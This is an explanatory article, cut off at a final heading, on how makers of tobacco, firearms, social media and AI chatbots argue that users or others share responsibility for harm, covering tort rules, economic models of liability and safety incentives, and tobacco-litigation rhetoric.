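# Shared-Responsibility Arguments in Disputes over Harmful Products, and Their Effect on AI Safety Incentives

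## What a shared-responsibility argument is

A shared-responsibility argument is a reply that a product's maker gives when people blame the product for harm. The maker argues that the duty to prevent the harm, or the blame for it, belongs partly to users, their families, other firms or society at large. Tobacco, firearms, gaming and social media firms have all made this argument, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make it too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the heading "Protecting young users online is a shared responsibility" in its 2025 document *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, a study of the language of the cigarette company Philip Morris International, examines a company video about smokers' freedom of choice that includes the line "You can't just say don't."

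People often draw conclusions about money and product design from sentences like these two, although neither sentence is about those subjects. They do this by treating three claims as one. The first is the fact that harm has several causes, which is nearly always true. The second is the policy that several parties should take care, which is often sensible. The third is the conclusion that the maker should therefore pay less or change its product less, which does not follow from the fact or the policy.

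Suppose a small child drowns in an unfenced hotel pool while the babysitter looks at a phone. The sitter's inattention and the missing fence both caused the death. Sitters should watch children, but whether the hotel should build a fence depends on what the fence would cost and how many drownings it would prevent. If sitters are often inattentive, that is a reason to build it.

One party's failure to meet a duty does not lessen another party's failure. Two guards who were each ordered to lock the same door, and who both forgot, have each failed completely. People are drawn to the opposite conclusion because they picture responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that any share assigned to the sitter must be subtracted from the hotel's. Compensation does work that way, since the payments for a $100,000 loss should add up to $100,000. A maker may still deserve little blame because its own contribution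 was small, but that would be true even if nobody else were at fault.

BMSG's *Personal responsibility rhetoric in tobacco- and obesity-related litigation, legislation and news coverage*, a project of a public-health research group, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for addressing it. These responsibilities can fall on different parties. For example, a scammer writes a fraudulent email, but the bank may be the only party able to stop the transfer.

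The conclusion that a maker should pay less or change less is sometimes right for other reasons. *The Limitations of Tort Law as a Public Health Tool* defends makers by arguing that tort law, under which injured people seek compensation, exists for those who had neither the information nor the ability to protect themselves. By that standard, an adult who understands a danger and can easily avoid it has a weak claim, while a twelve-year-old who becomes addicted to nicotine has a much stronger one. Even a maker who owes less under this standard may still have to change the product. For example, a court may refuse to compensate a careless worker while a regulator still orders a guard on the machine.

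### Who gets the blame, and who hears the argument

Shared-responsibility arguments most often blame users. Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family, blamed the opioid crisis on "irresponsible use" of the painkiller OxyContin, according to *Pills and the damage done*. *Corporate practices and health* recounts how car makers long held off stricter rules by presenting the driver as the problem. Both works come from critics of industry, who treat the argument as a diversion and write less about how often the drivers were actually drunk.

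When the user is a child, a firm may assign part of the responsibility to the family, usually by pointing to tools that parents must set up. When someone uses a product against a stranger, the firm may point to the criminal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave mock jurors a case in which a scammer uses AI to fake a kidnapping, with a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos. The scam succeeds because her husband does not check. The firm that offers the AI tool can point to the scammer, the wife or the husband. It may also point to another firm, since one company often develops a model and a different company deploys it. A 2026 Colorado law tells courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. Firms may also point to society, the vaguest of these parties, but nobody can sue society, so this version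 of the argument appears mostly in hearings and press statements.

Companies use the same phrase for different purposes with different audiences. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that cigarette companies used "freedom of choice" in court to mean that smokers alone were to blame for their illnesses, and in public relations to mean liberty and the right to smoke. In the industry's submissions to legislators, the phrase appears alongside "nanny state" and "adult choice", as documented in Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control. The audience also affects what the argument can achieve, since a jury can reduce one award, whereas a legislature can decline to pass a safety rule or can bar a whole class of claims from court.

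### How the law turns blame into money

Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person knew of a danger and chose to accept it. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, write that a defendant must prove the plaintiff understood the particular danger, chose voluntarily to face it and was willing to accept it. They sympathised with smokers who sued, but the elements they list are standard. In its classic form, the defence barred the plaintiff from recovering any damages. Most American states have since made it part of comparative negligence, so accepting a known risk reduces the award instead of eliminating it.

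Comparative negligence reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's percentage of fault. It largely replaced contributory negligence, an older rule that denies compensation to any victim who was at all at fault. Four states and the District of Columbia keep the older rule, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026. About ten states apply comparative negligence in its pure form, under which a victim who is 99% at fault still collects 1%. Most of the others deny compensation to a victim whose fault reaches a cut-off of 50% or, in more states, 51%. Recent changes favour defendants. Florida adopted a cut-off in 2023, Louisiana's took effect in January 2026, and New York adopted one for certain car-accident claims in May 2026. These counts are only a rough guide for product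 makers, because some states do not apply these schemes to product liability.

The cut-off can decide a case. In *Cipollone*, a New Jersey lawsuit that reached a verdict in 1988, the jury put 80% of the responsibility on the smoker, who had died. A pure rule would have allowed recovery of 20% of the damages on her failure-to-warn claims, but New Jersey's cut-off allowed none. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, explained both sides to The Wall Street Journal in *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Supporters of a cut-off think that at some point people are responsible for their own harm. Opponents see a "knife-edge problem", because a victim who is 49.9% responsible may collect a large sum while one who is 50.1% responsible collects nothing.

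A separate set of rules applies when two or more defendants are at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole award from any one of them. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The choice matters most when one defendant has no money, because it determines whether the other defendants or the victim must bear that share of the loss. *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, 2018, current to June 2026) counts seven states that use joint and several liability in full and fourteen that use several liability alone. The other twenty-nine combine the two rules, typically by making a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault is above a certain percentage.

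Two further doctrines help determine whether the maker is liable at all. Foreseeable misuse is improper use that a maker could have expected and may have a duty to design against. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though chairs are for sitting. An intervening cause is an event, often another person's act, that comes between the maker's conduct and the harm. If a court finds the event sufficiently independent and unforeseeable, the maker is not liable for the harm. In the cloned-voice example, a court would have to decide whether a firm that offers voice cloning could have expected fraud.

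### One loss under nine rules

In this example, a jury finds the victim of a $100,000 loss 30% at fault, the maker 50%, and a third party with no money 20%. Every row below uses these percentages, except where a rule makes them irrelevant.

| Rule | Victim collects from the maker |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 |
| Assumption of risk as a complete defence, if the maker proves it | $0 |
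| Third party's act as an intervening cause that releases the maker | $0 |
| Statutory immunity for the maker | $0 |
| Comparative negligence with several liability | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, with joint and several liability only for a defendant at 51% or more | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, with the insolvent party's portion respread | $62,500 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | $70,000 |
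| European Union directive, if the court deducts the victim's 30% | $70,000 |

The victim's 30% is below both cut-offs, so pure and modified comparative negligence give the same results here. The $62,500 is the maker's own $50,000 share plus $12,500 of the missing $20,000, which is divided between the victim and the maker in proportion to their fault, 30 to 50. The victim absorbs the other $7,500. Nguyen and colleagues found that American courts and statutes that reallocate an uncollectible portion usually divide it in proportion to fault and seldom equally.

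It also matters whom the maker blames. If the jury moves ten points of fault from the maker to the victim, the maker saves $10,000 under either several or joint and several liability. If the jury moves those points to the insolvent third party instead, the maker saves $10,000 under several liability but nothing under joint and several liability. Moving twenty points to the victim brings the victim to 50%, which ends the claim in ten states. The difference is greatest in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which combine contributory negligence with full joint and several liability. In those states, the maker can avoid the entire award if the jury assigns the victim even one point of fault, but it saves nothing by shifting blame to an insolvent third party.

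Manufacturers do not always ask juries to reduce damages for the plaintiff's share of the fault. Smokers won four trials between 1996 and 1999, and in all four the tobacco company had waived the comparative-negligence defence. Daynard and Gottlieb think the companies hoped that jurors who felt the smoker was at fault, but could not assign a percentage, would find entirely for the defence. If so, the percentages that juries assign will understate how much the argument influences verdicts.

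European law sets part of the division of responsibility in advance. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, though the victim's own fault may reduce or cancel it. Judges must consider "reasonably foreseeable use" when they decide whether a product is defective, and a maker cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. A child is not responsible for a parent, so under the directive's wording a parent's lapse seems to count as a third party's and not reduce the child's claim.

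### Section 230 and statutory immunity

Statutory immunity is a law that bars certain lawsuits against an industry regardless of the facts. Congress passed such a law for gun makers in 2005 and for internet services in 1996, the latter as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. State-law claims that conflict with this rule fail. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and since 2018 it has allowed some sex-trafficking claims.

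Defenders of the shared-responsibility argument see it as an ordinary moral rule. *Section 230* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes the principle as responsibility for our own actions and statements, and adds that Congress had to protect the services that carry users' speech for that speech to thrive. This accurately describes who wrote a defamatory post, but it is a less complete account of why a post reached a particular teenager, which may depend on how the service ranks and recommends posts.

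Section 230 also gives families a role in protecting children online. Its stated policies include encouraging technologies that "maximize user control" and filters that help parents restrict what children see. A service must tell new customers that parental controls are commercially available, but the section does not require it to supply them or turn anything on. Congress was relying on user-side tools, which work only if a user or parent finds and uses them, rather than default protections, which work unless someone turns them off.

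The immunity covers only information from "another" provider, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that played even a small part in creating harmful content therefore loses this protection for that content entirely, rather than in proportion to its role. Plaintiffs accordingly try to show that the harm came from the company's own design or words, which they can readily argue about a chatbot because it composes its answers.

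### From the argument to the product

A shared-responsibility argument makes products less safe only if it changes how people allocate blame, the new allocation lowers the maker's expected cost, and the lower cost changes the product's design. The second step depends on the maker's share, which is the fraction of a harm's expected cost that falls on the firm that designed the product. In the worked case, that share ranges from zero to 70%. The third step depends on the safety incentive, which is the gain a firm expects from making its product safer, including the liability, regulation and lost business it avoids.

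An argument can shift blame without changing what the maker pays, and what the maker pays can change without any change in the product. Jurors may accept that a criminal deserves much of the blame, but joint and several liability may still leave the maker paying the same amount. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, whose 1944 opinion Nguyen and colleagues quote, favoured strict liability (liability without proof of negligence) partly because a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A manufacturer that does this may raise its prices and leave the design alone. A firm with complete immunity, on the other hand, may add a safeguard because customers are leaving or a regulator is watching. So an experiment in which people blame users more is evidence only about blame, and a fall in damages payments does not by itself show that anyone built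 a worse product.

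## Economic models of divided responsibility

Since the 1960s, economists have studied when a firm that expects to pay less for harm will spend less on safety. Their central result is that a maker can share responsibility with its users and still have every financial reason to make a safe product, if what it pays depends on how careful it was. If the maker instead pays a fixed fraction of the harm regardless of its care, it will spend less on safety when that fraction is smaller.

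### Accidents that two parties can prevent

Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, gave the first formal proof that negligence rules can lead both parties to an accident to take the right amount of care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, presents the model in its standard form. Let x be what the maker spends on care, y what the user spends, p(x,y) the probability of an accident, and H the size of the harm. The best outcome is the one that minimises the total cost:

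x + y + p(x,y)H

This is usually not the outcome with the fewest accidents, because preventing the last few can cost more than the harm they do.

Shavell illustrates the model with a possible loss of 100. His example involves an injurer and a victim who are strangers, such as a driver and a cyclist, but the arithmetic is the same for a product's maker and its user.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
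|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| User only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Maker only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

Both parties should take care here. If the law never holds the maker liable, the maker spends nothing, the user spends 2 to avoid an expected loss of 3, and the total is 14. If the maker must pay for every accident, it takes care, but a user who expects full compensation has no financial reason to do the same, and the total is 13.

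A negligence rule can achieve a total cost of 11. Suppose courts require the maker to take the care that costs 3. The maker complies, because it then pays only 3, whereas not complying would expose it to expected liability of 12. The user bears the remaining losses, and so spends 2 to reduce them from 10 to 6. The total is the maker's 3, the user's 2 and the remaining losses of 6.

Comparative negligence produces the same result, because it divides losses only when both parties were careless. A maker that expects its users to be careful knows that if it is careless, it alone will be at fault and will have to pay for the whole loss. Under these conditions, the maker can truthfully say that users share the responsibility, and courts can accept this, without reducing the maker's safety incentive.

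But real users are often careless, and makers know it. In Shavell's example, expected harm is 15 when both sides are careless. Under contributory negligence, careless users collect nothing, so the maker saves 3 by taking no care. Under comparative negligence, the maker pays its percentage of the 15, so spending 3 to escape liability is worthwhile if that percentage is above 20%. A state with a cut-off on the user's share of fault gives the same result as contributory negligence whenever juries put most of the blame on users. *Incentives to Take Care Under Contributory and Comparative Fault* identifies other cases where the two rules lead to different results because one party's care makes the other's much more useful.

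The model also relies on courts to set the right standard, which they often try to do roughly as an economist would. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. But a standard can cover only what a court can observe, which excludes, in Shavell's example, how often a driver checks the mirror. A court can easily find out whether a chatbot displayed a crisis hotline, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer tested long conversations thoroughly enough. A firm that must pay for all harm has a reason to take precautions of both kinds.

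Negligence rules also do little to limit how much of a risky activity people engage in. Shavell imagines an activity that costs 3 in care each time and still causes expected harm of 10. Doing it a third time is worth 9 to the person involved. Under a negligence rule, a careful person owes nothing for the harm, so this person spends 3 on care and goes ahead, although the total cost is 13. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is how many people to offer a chatbot to and for what purposes. Strict liability would make the developer take into account the harm that remains despite careful design. Outside product cases, American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues that exempting dangerous activities because they are common is a serious mistake.

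Shavell (1980) proved in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that no liability rule can get the activity of both sides right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, but any payment from one to the other reduces the recipient's loss. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi (2003), in *The Economics of Tort Law*, likewise conclude that tort law has to choose among imperfect solutions. A fine can make both sides bear the full loss if the maker pays the state an amount equal to the harm and the victim goes uncompensated. That would be harsh on victims, but it shows that the two sides' incentives do not have to add up to 100% of the loss, as their shares do under compensation.

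### When a smaller share means a less safe product

Now suppose that the maker pays a fixed share of the harm, s, however careful it is. This could happen under strict liability if juries assigned users about the same percentage in every case. Suppose also that expected harm is 100/(1+x), so that each extra unit of spending prevents less harm than the one before. The maker chooses x to minimise its own cost:

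x + 100s/(1+x)

An extra unit of spending saves the maker 100s/(1+x)². The maker stops spending when that saving falls to 1, so it spends x = 10√s − 1.

| Maker's share | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Maker's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 3 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

When the maker's share falls from 100% to 25%, the maker saves 10 and everyone else loses 15. A cut raises expected harm more when the share is already small. Halving the share from 100% to 50% adds about 4, whereas halving it from 10% to 5% adds about 13.

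When losses are shared, unlike under a negligence rule, being careful does not free the maker from liability. Economists long thought that both parties would take proper care only if liability dropped suddenly at the legal standard, as it does under negligence. Feldman (2008) describes a rule that divides losses smoothly and still gets both parties to take proper care, because each party's share depends on how careful it was. Sharing therefore does not by itself reduce the maker's incentive to be careful, but the incentive falls when the maker's share is the same for a safe design as for a dangerous one.

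Many safety decisions are also yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fit a guard on a saw. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents 60 of expected harm. Installing it saves the maker 60s in expected liability, so the maker installs it only if s is above 1/6, or about 17%. The maker would keep the safeguard if its share fell from 100% to 20%, but would drop it if the share fell further to 15%, leaving society 50 worse off. A study that finds no change in a product after a large cut in liability therefore cannot rule out a big change after a slightly larger cut.

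If the shares in the earlier table of nine rules applied to every accident, the maker would install the safeguard only under the five rules that make it pay. In this example, moving ten or twenty points of blame to the user affects safety only if it triggers a rule that ends the claim.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1961, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi began to analyse how liability affects accidents. His best-known idea is that the law should place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer can eliminate a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can eliminate it by spending 20. Only the injurer should act, because a second precaution would be wasted.

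This idea often supports default protections over user-side tools. Suppose a firm could either switch on a filter for a million teenagers' accounts at a one-off cost of $1 million, or ask each teenager's parent to find the setting, which takes fifteen minutes. If a parent's time is worth $20 an hour, the second approach costs $5 million, and it protects only the teenagers whose parents do it.

The idea can also favour the maker. A parent may know that a teenager has an eating disorder, while the maker could find out only by asking every user intrusive questions. The parent is then better placed to monitor the teenager's conversations about food, and a maker that argues this is the parent's responsibility may be describing the most sensible arrangement.

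Shavell warns that the idea can mislead, because it fits only accidents that either party could prevent alone. In most accidents both parties should do something, so it is safer to apply the test to each precaution than to the accident as a whole. For example, people getting out of a car should check for cyclists, because looking is easier than riding slowly enough to stop for any door, but cyclists should still use lights at night.

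### When users harm other people

Products sometimes harm people other than their users, as when a lawnmower throws a stone into a neighbour's eye or a gun owner shoots someone. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when the manufacturer should pay for such harm. In the paper's model, manufacturers compete on price and safety, buyers can see how safe each product is, and both manufacturers and users can reduce the risk.

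If users can afford to pay for all the harm they cause, they alone should be liable. This only partly supports makers who blame users, because it depends on liable users demanding safer products. A gun owner who would owe $1 million after an accidental shooting has good reason to store the gun carefully and to pay extra for one with a built-in lock. Manufacturers then fit locks because their customers want them.

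If a product causes $1 million in harm, a user with $50,000 can lose only 5% of that sum, and so has less reason to pay for safety. Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule in such cases makes the user pay first, up to the full value of their assets, and the manufacturer pay the rest. Here the user would pay $50,000 and the manufacturer $950,000. The user will still be less careful than is ideal, but the user and manufacturer together now face the whole loss, so the market supplies a properly safe design. The price also rises to reflect the harm, and people buy less of the product.

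According to Hay and Spier, similar results hold for users who have money but will probably never be held responsible. The scammer with the cloned voice may be rich, but will pay nothing if nobody can find him. A maker that blames the criminal is right about who did wrong, but the criminal is also the person whom liability is least likely to deter, and in this model that is a reason for the maker to pay. American courts, however, have traditionally refused to hold makers liable when a customer deliberately uses a working product to injure someone.

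Holding the maker liable can also backfire. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 potential buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm and values the product at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the maker is not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, it must charge $13 to cover the average harm, and the 99 harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, which the harmful buyer is willing to pay. The harm is unchanged, and the 99 harmless buyers go without a product they wanted.

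This example assumes that nobody can make the product safer, so liability cannot improve the design. It also assumes that the maker cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart, and that harmful buyers care less about the price. If harmful buyers care more about the price, they stop buying first, and the rule works better than making users alone liable.

Differences in wealth cause another problem. Rich customers already pay for the harm they do, so they pay twice when the price also covers poorer customers' accidents. In the model, firms respond by selling rich customers a version with safety features that cost more than they are worth. Manufacturer liability is still the better rule if enough users cannot pay for the harm they do.

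Hay and Spier leave open how many firms should be liable when someone uses several firms' products to cause harm. They use the example of Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City with fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, the fuel and the truck should all have had to pay.

### Users who misjudge the risk

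When the user is also the victim, the need for liability depends on what buyers know. Shavell's 1980 article uses the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the law does not need to make restaurants liable, because diners will avoid the dirty ones. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for doing so, because diners cannot tell that it is cleaner, so kitchens stay dirty. Diners who know this and eat there anyway have assumed the risk in an ordinary sense, but Shavell concludes that courts should not accept that defence here, because accepting it gives restaurants no reason to clean.

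Buyers who underestimate the risk also buy too much. To include them in the worked example, let k be the fraction of their own uncompensated harm that buyers consider when they compare products. A maker in a competitive market then designs its product as if its share were s + k(1−s). Suppose the maker's legal share is 25%. If buyers consider all of the remaining harm, the maker behaves as if it bore 100% and spends 9. If they consider a fifth of it, the maker behaves as if it bore 40% and spends about 5.3. If they ignore it, the maker spends 4. A shared-responsibility argument that courts accept therefore does the most damage where buyers are least aware of the danger. The argument can also raise awareness, for example when a maker tells users plainly what could go wrong and what they need to do about it.

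In Shavell's model, strict liability with a defence against careless users deals with buyers' misjudgment of risk by adding the cost of accidents to the product's price. Even buyers who think a product is harmless then pay for its risks. This solution is weaker for a free chatbot, which has no price to raise. It also fails for deaths, as Shavell notes, because no payment can compensate the person who died.

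### Children as users

The two-party model fits young children poorly. A young child cannot judge the danger, has no money and does not know the liability rules, so the child's care hardly responds to the law. The accident then resembles what Shavell calls a unilateral accident, which only the injurer can prevent. Strict liability then gives the injurer the right incentives for both care and activity level, without the risk of making victims careless.

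Parents complicate this, since they can take precautions on a child's behalf. Makers may argue that full compensation would make parents careless. That is plausible for small losses, such as a child's unauthorised purchases in a game, but much less so for serious injuries. Shavell points out that victims already have a reason to be careful when money cannot fully make up for the harm. A parent who might lose a child has an even stronger reason, and reducing the compensation would add little to it. Parents who fail to act are more likely to lack time, technical knowledge or awareness of the danger, none of which a smaller award would provide.

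### Harms that nobody can trace

The maker's share of the harm also depends on how often victims win compensation. Suppose juries assign the maker 50% of the fault, but only one victim in four can trace the harm to the product and win a claim. The maker then bears 12.5% of the harm, which is too little for it to install the safeguard in the worked example. Even a maker that pays in full whenever it loses bears only 10% of the harm if nine out of ten victims never find out what hurt them.

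Economists usually propose multiplying the damages. If victims win one case in ten, requiring the maker to pay ten times the harm restores its full share. This requires an estimate of how often victims win, which is hard to make when the missing cases are the ones nobody noticed. A tax on each sale would avoid the need to trace individual harms, but Hay and Spier point out that it does not by itself reward a safer design, since the maker pays the same amount however safe the product is. Safety regulation also avoids tracing individual victims, though regulators usually know less than the maker about what is technically possible.

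### Safety in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider develops an AI model and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, use it in chatbots that answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost and the provider loses nothing directly.

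The provider still has a reason to invest, because agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it collects only part of what they gain. Suppose that $1 million of extra safety training would save five agencies $400,000 each. The total saving is $2 million, so the training is worthwhile. If the provider's bargaining power earns it 40% of that saving, it receives $800,000 and does not invest. The agencies would benefit from jointly paying the provider to do more, but each one negotiates separately.

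Competition among the agencies can push investment up, because an agency that reduces its accident costs can expand and take business from its rivals. The agency gains from that business, but the industry as a whole gains much less. With five firms selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each firm gains about 2.3 times as much from a cut in its own costs as the whole industry does. The firms therefore invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, but slightly less than would maximise the combined benefit to firms and consumers, even before counting any harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. Stronger competition can also reduce investment by shrinking the profits that fund it.

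Tsoy also considers laws that make the provider liable. If such a law only moves existing liability from the agencies, safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the new cost and everyone's investment and profits stay the same. If the law adds liability that no firm bore before, preventing accidents becomes more valuable, but the whole business becomes less profitable. Investment then rises if safety training can prevent most of the new costs, and may fall if it cannot.

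So it matters whether the maker shifts blame to a business partner or to someone else. The provider and the agency can undo any division of liability between them by changing the fee. When they shift blame to a stranger, or to a user unaware of the risk, no fee changes to offset it, so the two firms together have less reason to prevent the harm. Disputes between developers and deployers, like those that courts must settle under the Colorado law, may therefore matter less for safety than disputes between those firms and the public, but only if both firms can pay. Blaming a deployer that has no money weakens the incentive to prevent harm, much as blaming an untraceable scammer does.

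In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the provider or the agencies does not lower overall investment and can raise it, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, similar agencies and an AI system that gives its users only a modest cost advantage. It leaves out catastrophic risks and developers that offer a chatbot directly to the public.

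### Assumptions that chatbots break

Most of these models treat the maker's care and the user's care as separate choices, but a chatbot can change how careful its user is. It may encourage someone to see a doctor or discourage a teenager from talking to a parent. If a jury then blames the user for not seeking help, it may be counting an effect of the product as the user's own fault. This would reduce the maker's share of responsibility because of the same behaviour that made the product dangerous.

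Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers typically cannot control how people use a product after the sale. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can scan conversations for signs of danger, close accounts and change the product for everyone at once. This control makes the company the cheapest cost avoider for more kinds of harm than a lawnmower manufacturer. It also weakens the example of the 99 harmless buyers, since the company can try to restrict the harmful user without raising everyone's price. Monitoring also reduces privacy and can lead to mistaken bans. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download gives up most of this control and is much closer to the manufacturer Hay and Spier describe.

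In the standard model, harm also rises in proportion to use, so the tenth hour is as dangerous as the first. This assumption may be wrong for chatbots if the danger builds up over long conversations. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum studied products whose harm accumulates in this way. They found that the maker has to decide how safe to make the product and how much to sell together, but that strict liability with a defence for cases where the user was careless still works well.

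Courts would also need to know what proper care is, and for chatbots the answer may change between a product's design and the trial. This uncertainty does not always favour the maker. Shavell notes that a firm may take more care than the law requires to avoid being mistakenly found negligent.

Even a maker that is fully liable may not be able to pay. A firm worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most 5% of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists this limit, a race for market share, and overconfident founders among the distortions that affect leading AI developers. Trout expects these distortions to matter more for catastrophes that strike outsiders than for ordinary product accidents, where customers also put pressure on the firm. Trout proposes mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the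 company did not fund the research.

Overconfidence is a particular problem for strict liability, which relies on the maker's own estimate of the danger. The economist Luigi Franzoni modeled cases in which the injurer and the victim disagree about the probability of harm. When the injurer's estimate is lower, the best rule in the model is strict liability with damages larger than the loss. If damages only equaled the loss, a developer that believes its chatbot is harmless would spend almost nothing on safety, even if it expected to pay for every injury.

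## The record of tobacco and firearms firms

Cigarette makers and gun makers have argued for decades that someone else is responsible for the harm their products do. Cigarette makers had to persuade juries, and they succeeded for about forty years before they began to lose. They now pay billions of dollars a year and still sell a product about as deadly as before. Gun makers persuaded Congress, which in 2005 barred most lawsuits against them.

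### When cigarette firms began to blame smokers

The cigarette industry's first public defence was that its product was harmless. *Cigarettes become a dangerous product* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2014) examined news coverage, legislative testimony and internal industry documents from 1952 to 1965, and found almost no talk of personal responsibility. The industry denied that cigarettes harm health in more than three-quarters of its documents, according to *Framing health* (2013), a Berkeley Media Studies Group press release about the study. The few people who discussed blame divided it between smokers and the industry, and the public debate was about how, rather than whether, the government should act.

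A firm that calls its product harmless cannot easily also argue that its customers knew the danger. Daynard and Gottlieb point out that cigarette companies still ended up arguing both that smoking had not caused the plaintiff's illness and that the plaintiff had known it might. The second argument became more useful as medical evidence undermined the first.

The tobacco industry's public arguments changed in the late 1970s. Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues (2014), in *The origins of personal responsibility rhetoric in news coverage*, studied news stories from 1966 to 1991. They found that industry representatives began to use personal-responsibility arguments regularly in 1977 and relied mainly on them in public by the mid-1980s. Regular use began before the Reagan administration took office in 1981, so the industry did not simply borrow that administration's language.

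In the early 1970s the tobacco industry mostly defended smoking as a personal freedom that regulation would violate (Mejia 2014, *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*). By the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing, it described smoking as an informed choice whose consequences belonged to the smoker. These claims are separate, since someone can believe that adults should be free to smoke and also that a company that misled them should pay for their treatment. Friedman and colleagues argue that the language of blame spread from the courtroom into the industry's public relations.

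These studies share most of their authors, some of whom worked to support lawsuits against the industry. The dates they give are for the argument's public use. The industry may have used it in court earlier, since Daynard and Gottlieb describe blaming the smoker as a cornerstone of the defence from the 1950s onwards.

Federal warning labels helped tobacco firms argue that smokers shared responsibility for the harm. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring every pack and every advertisement to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a milder warning on packs alone, as the Supreme Court recounts in a 1992 opinion published by FindLaw. From then on, defence lawyers could use the warning, which was meant to protect smokers, as evidence against them by telling juries that the smoker had seen it on every pack.

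### How defence lawyers put the smoker on trial

In 1983 or 1984, lawyers from Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defended cigarette companies, ran mock trials to prepare for coming lawsuits. Their memo concluded that "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff." In the mock trials, plaintiffs did better when jurors thought about the companies' conduct, and defendants did better when jurors thought about the smoker's choices and history.

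*Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, by Risi and Proctor, includes the memo and tests whether later lawyers followed this advice. The two Stanford historians collected 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials between 2008 and 2016, with about 10.6 million words from plaintiffs' lawyers and 10.7 million from the defence. They used one measure to compare how often each side used a term overall, and another to check whether the difference held from trial to trial, so that one lawyer's verbal habits would not distort the result.

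Plaintiffs' lawyers used "customer" almost twenty times as often as defence lawyers, who preferred "smoker". Defence lawyers said that people had "passed away", while plaintiffs' lawyers said that something had "killed" them. The most consistent difference was in pronouns. If one closing argument is drawn at random from each side, there is a 96% chance that the plaintiff's uses "they" more often, usually to mean the companies. Defence lawyers used "he" and "she" more often, usually to mean the smoker or a relative.

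The phrase "free choice" appears 450 times in plaintiffs' closing arguments and only 32 times in the defence's. Plaintiffs' lawyers often quoted an admission in a 1980 industry document that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The defence usually argued that smokers had chosen freely without using the phrase, by listing the smoker's "decisions" and the warnings that relatives had given. When a husband had begged his wife to quit, the defence used this as evidence that she knew the danger. In one case the defence also blamed the smoker's father, from whom she had stolen her first cigarette.

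Some of this is ordinary advocacy, since lawyers defending against any injury claim talk about the claimant. The study did not compare tobacco trials with trials over other products. Florida plaintiffs also had to prove that the smoker was addicted, which forced both sides to discuss the smoker's life. Risi and Proctor did not compare the language with the verdicts, so their study cannot show whether the language won cases. Proctor has testified for smokers as an expert witness.

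### The Cipollone case

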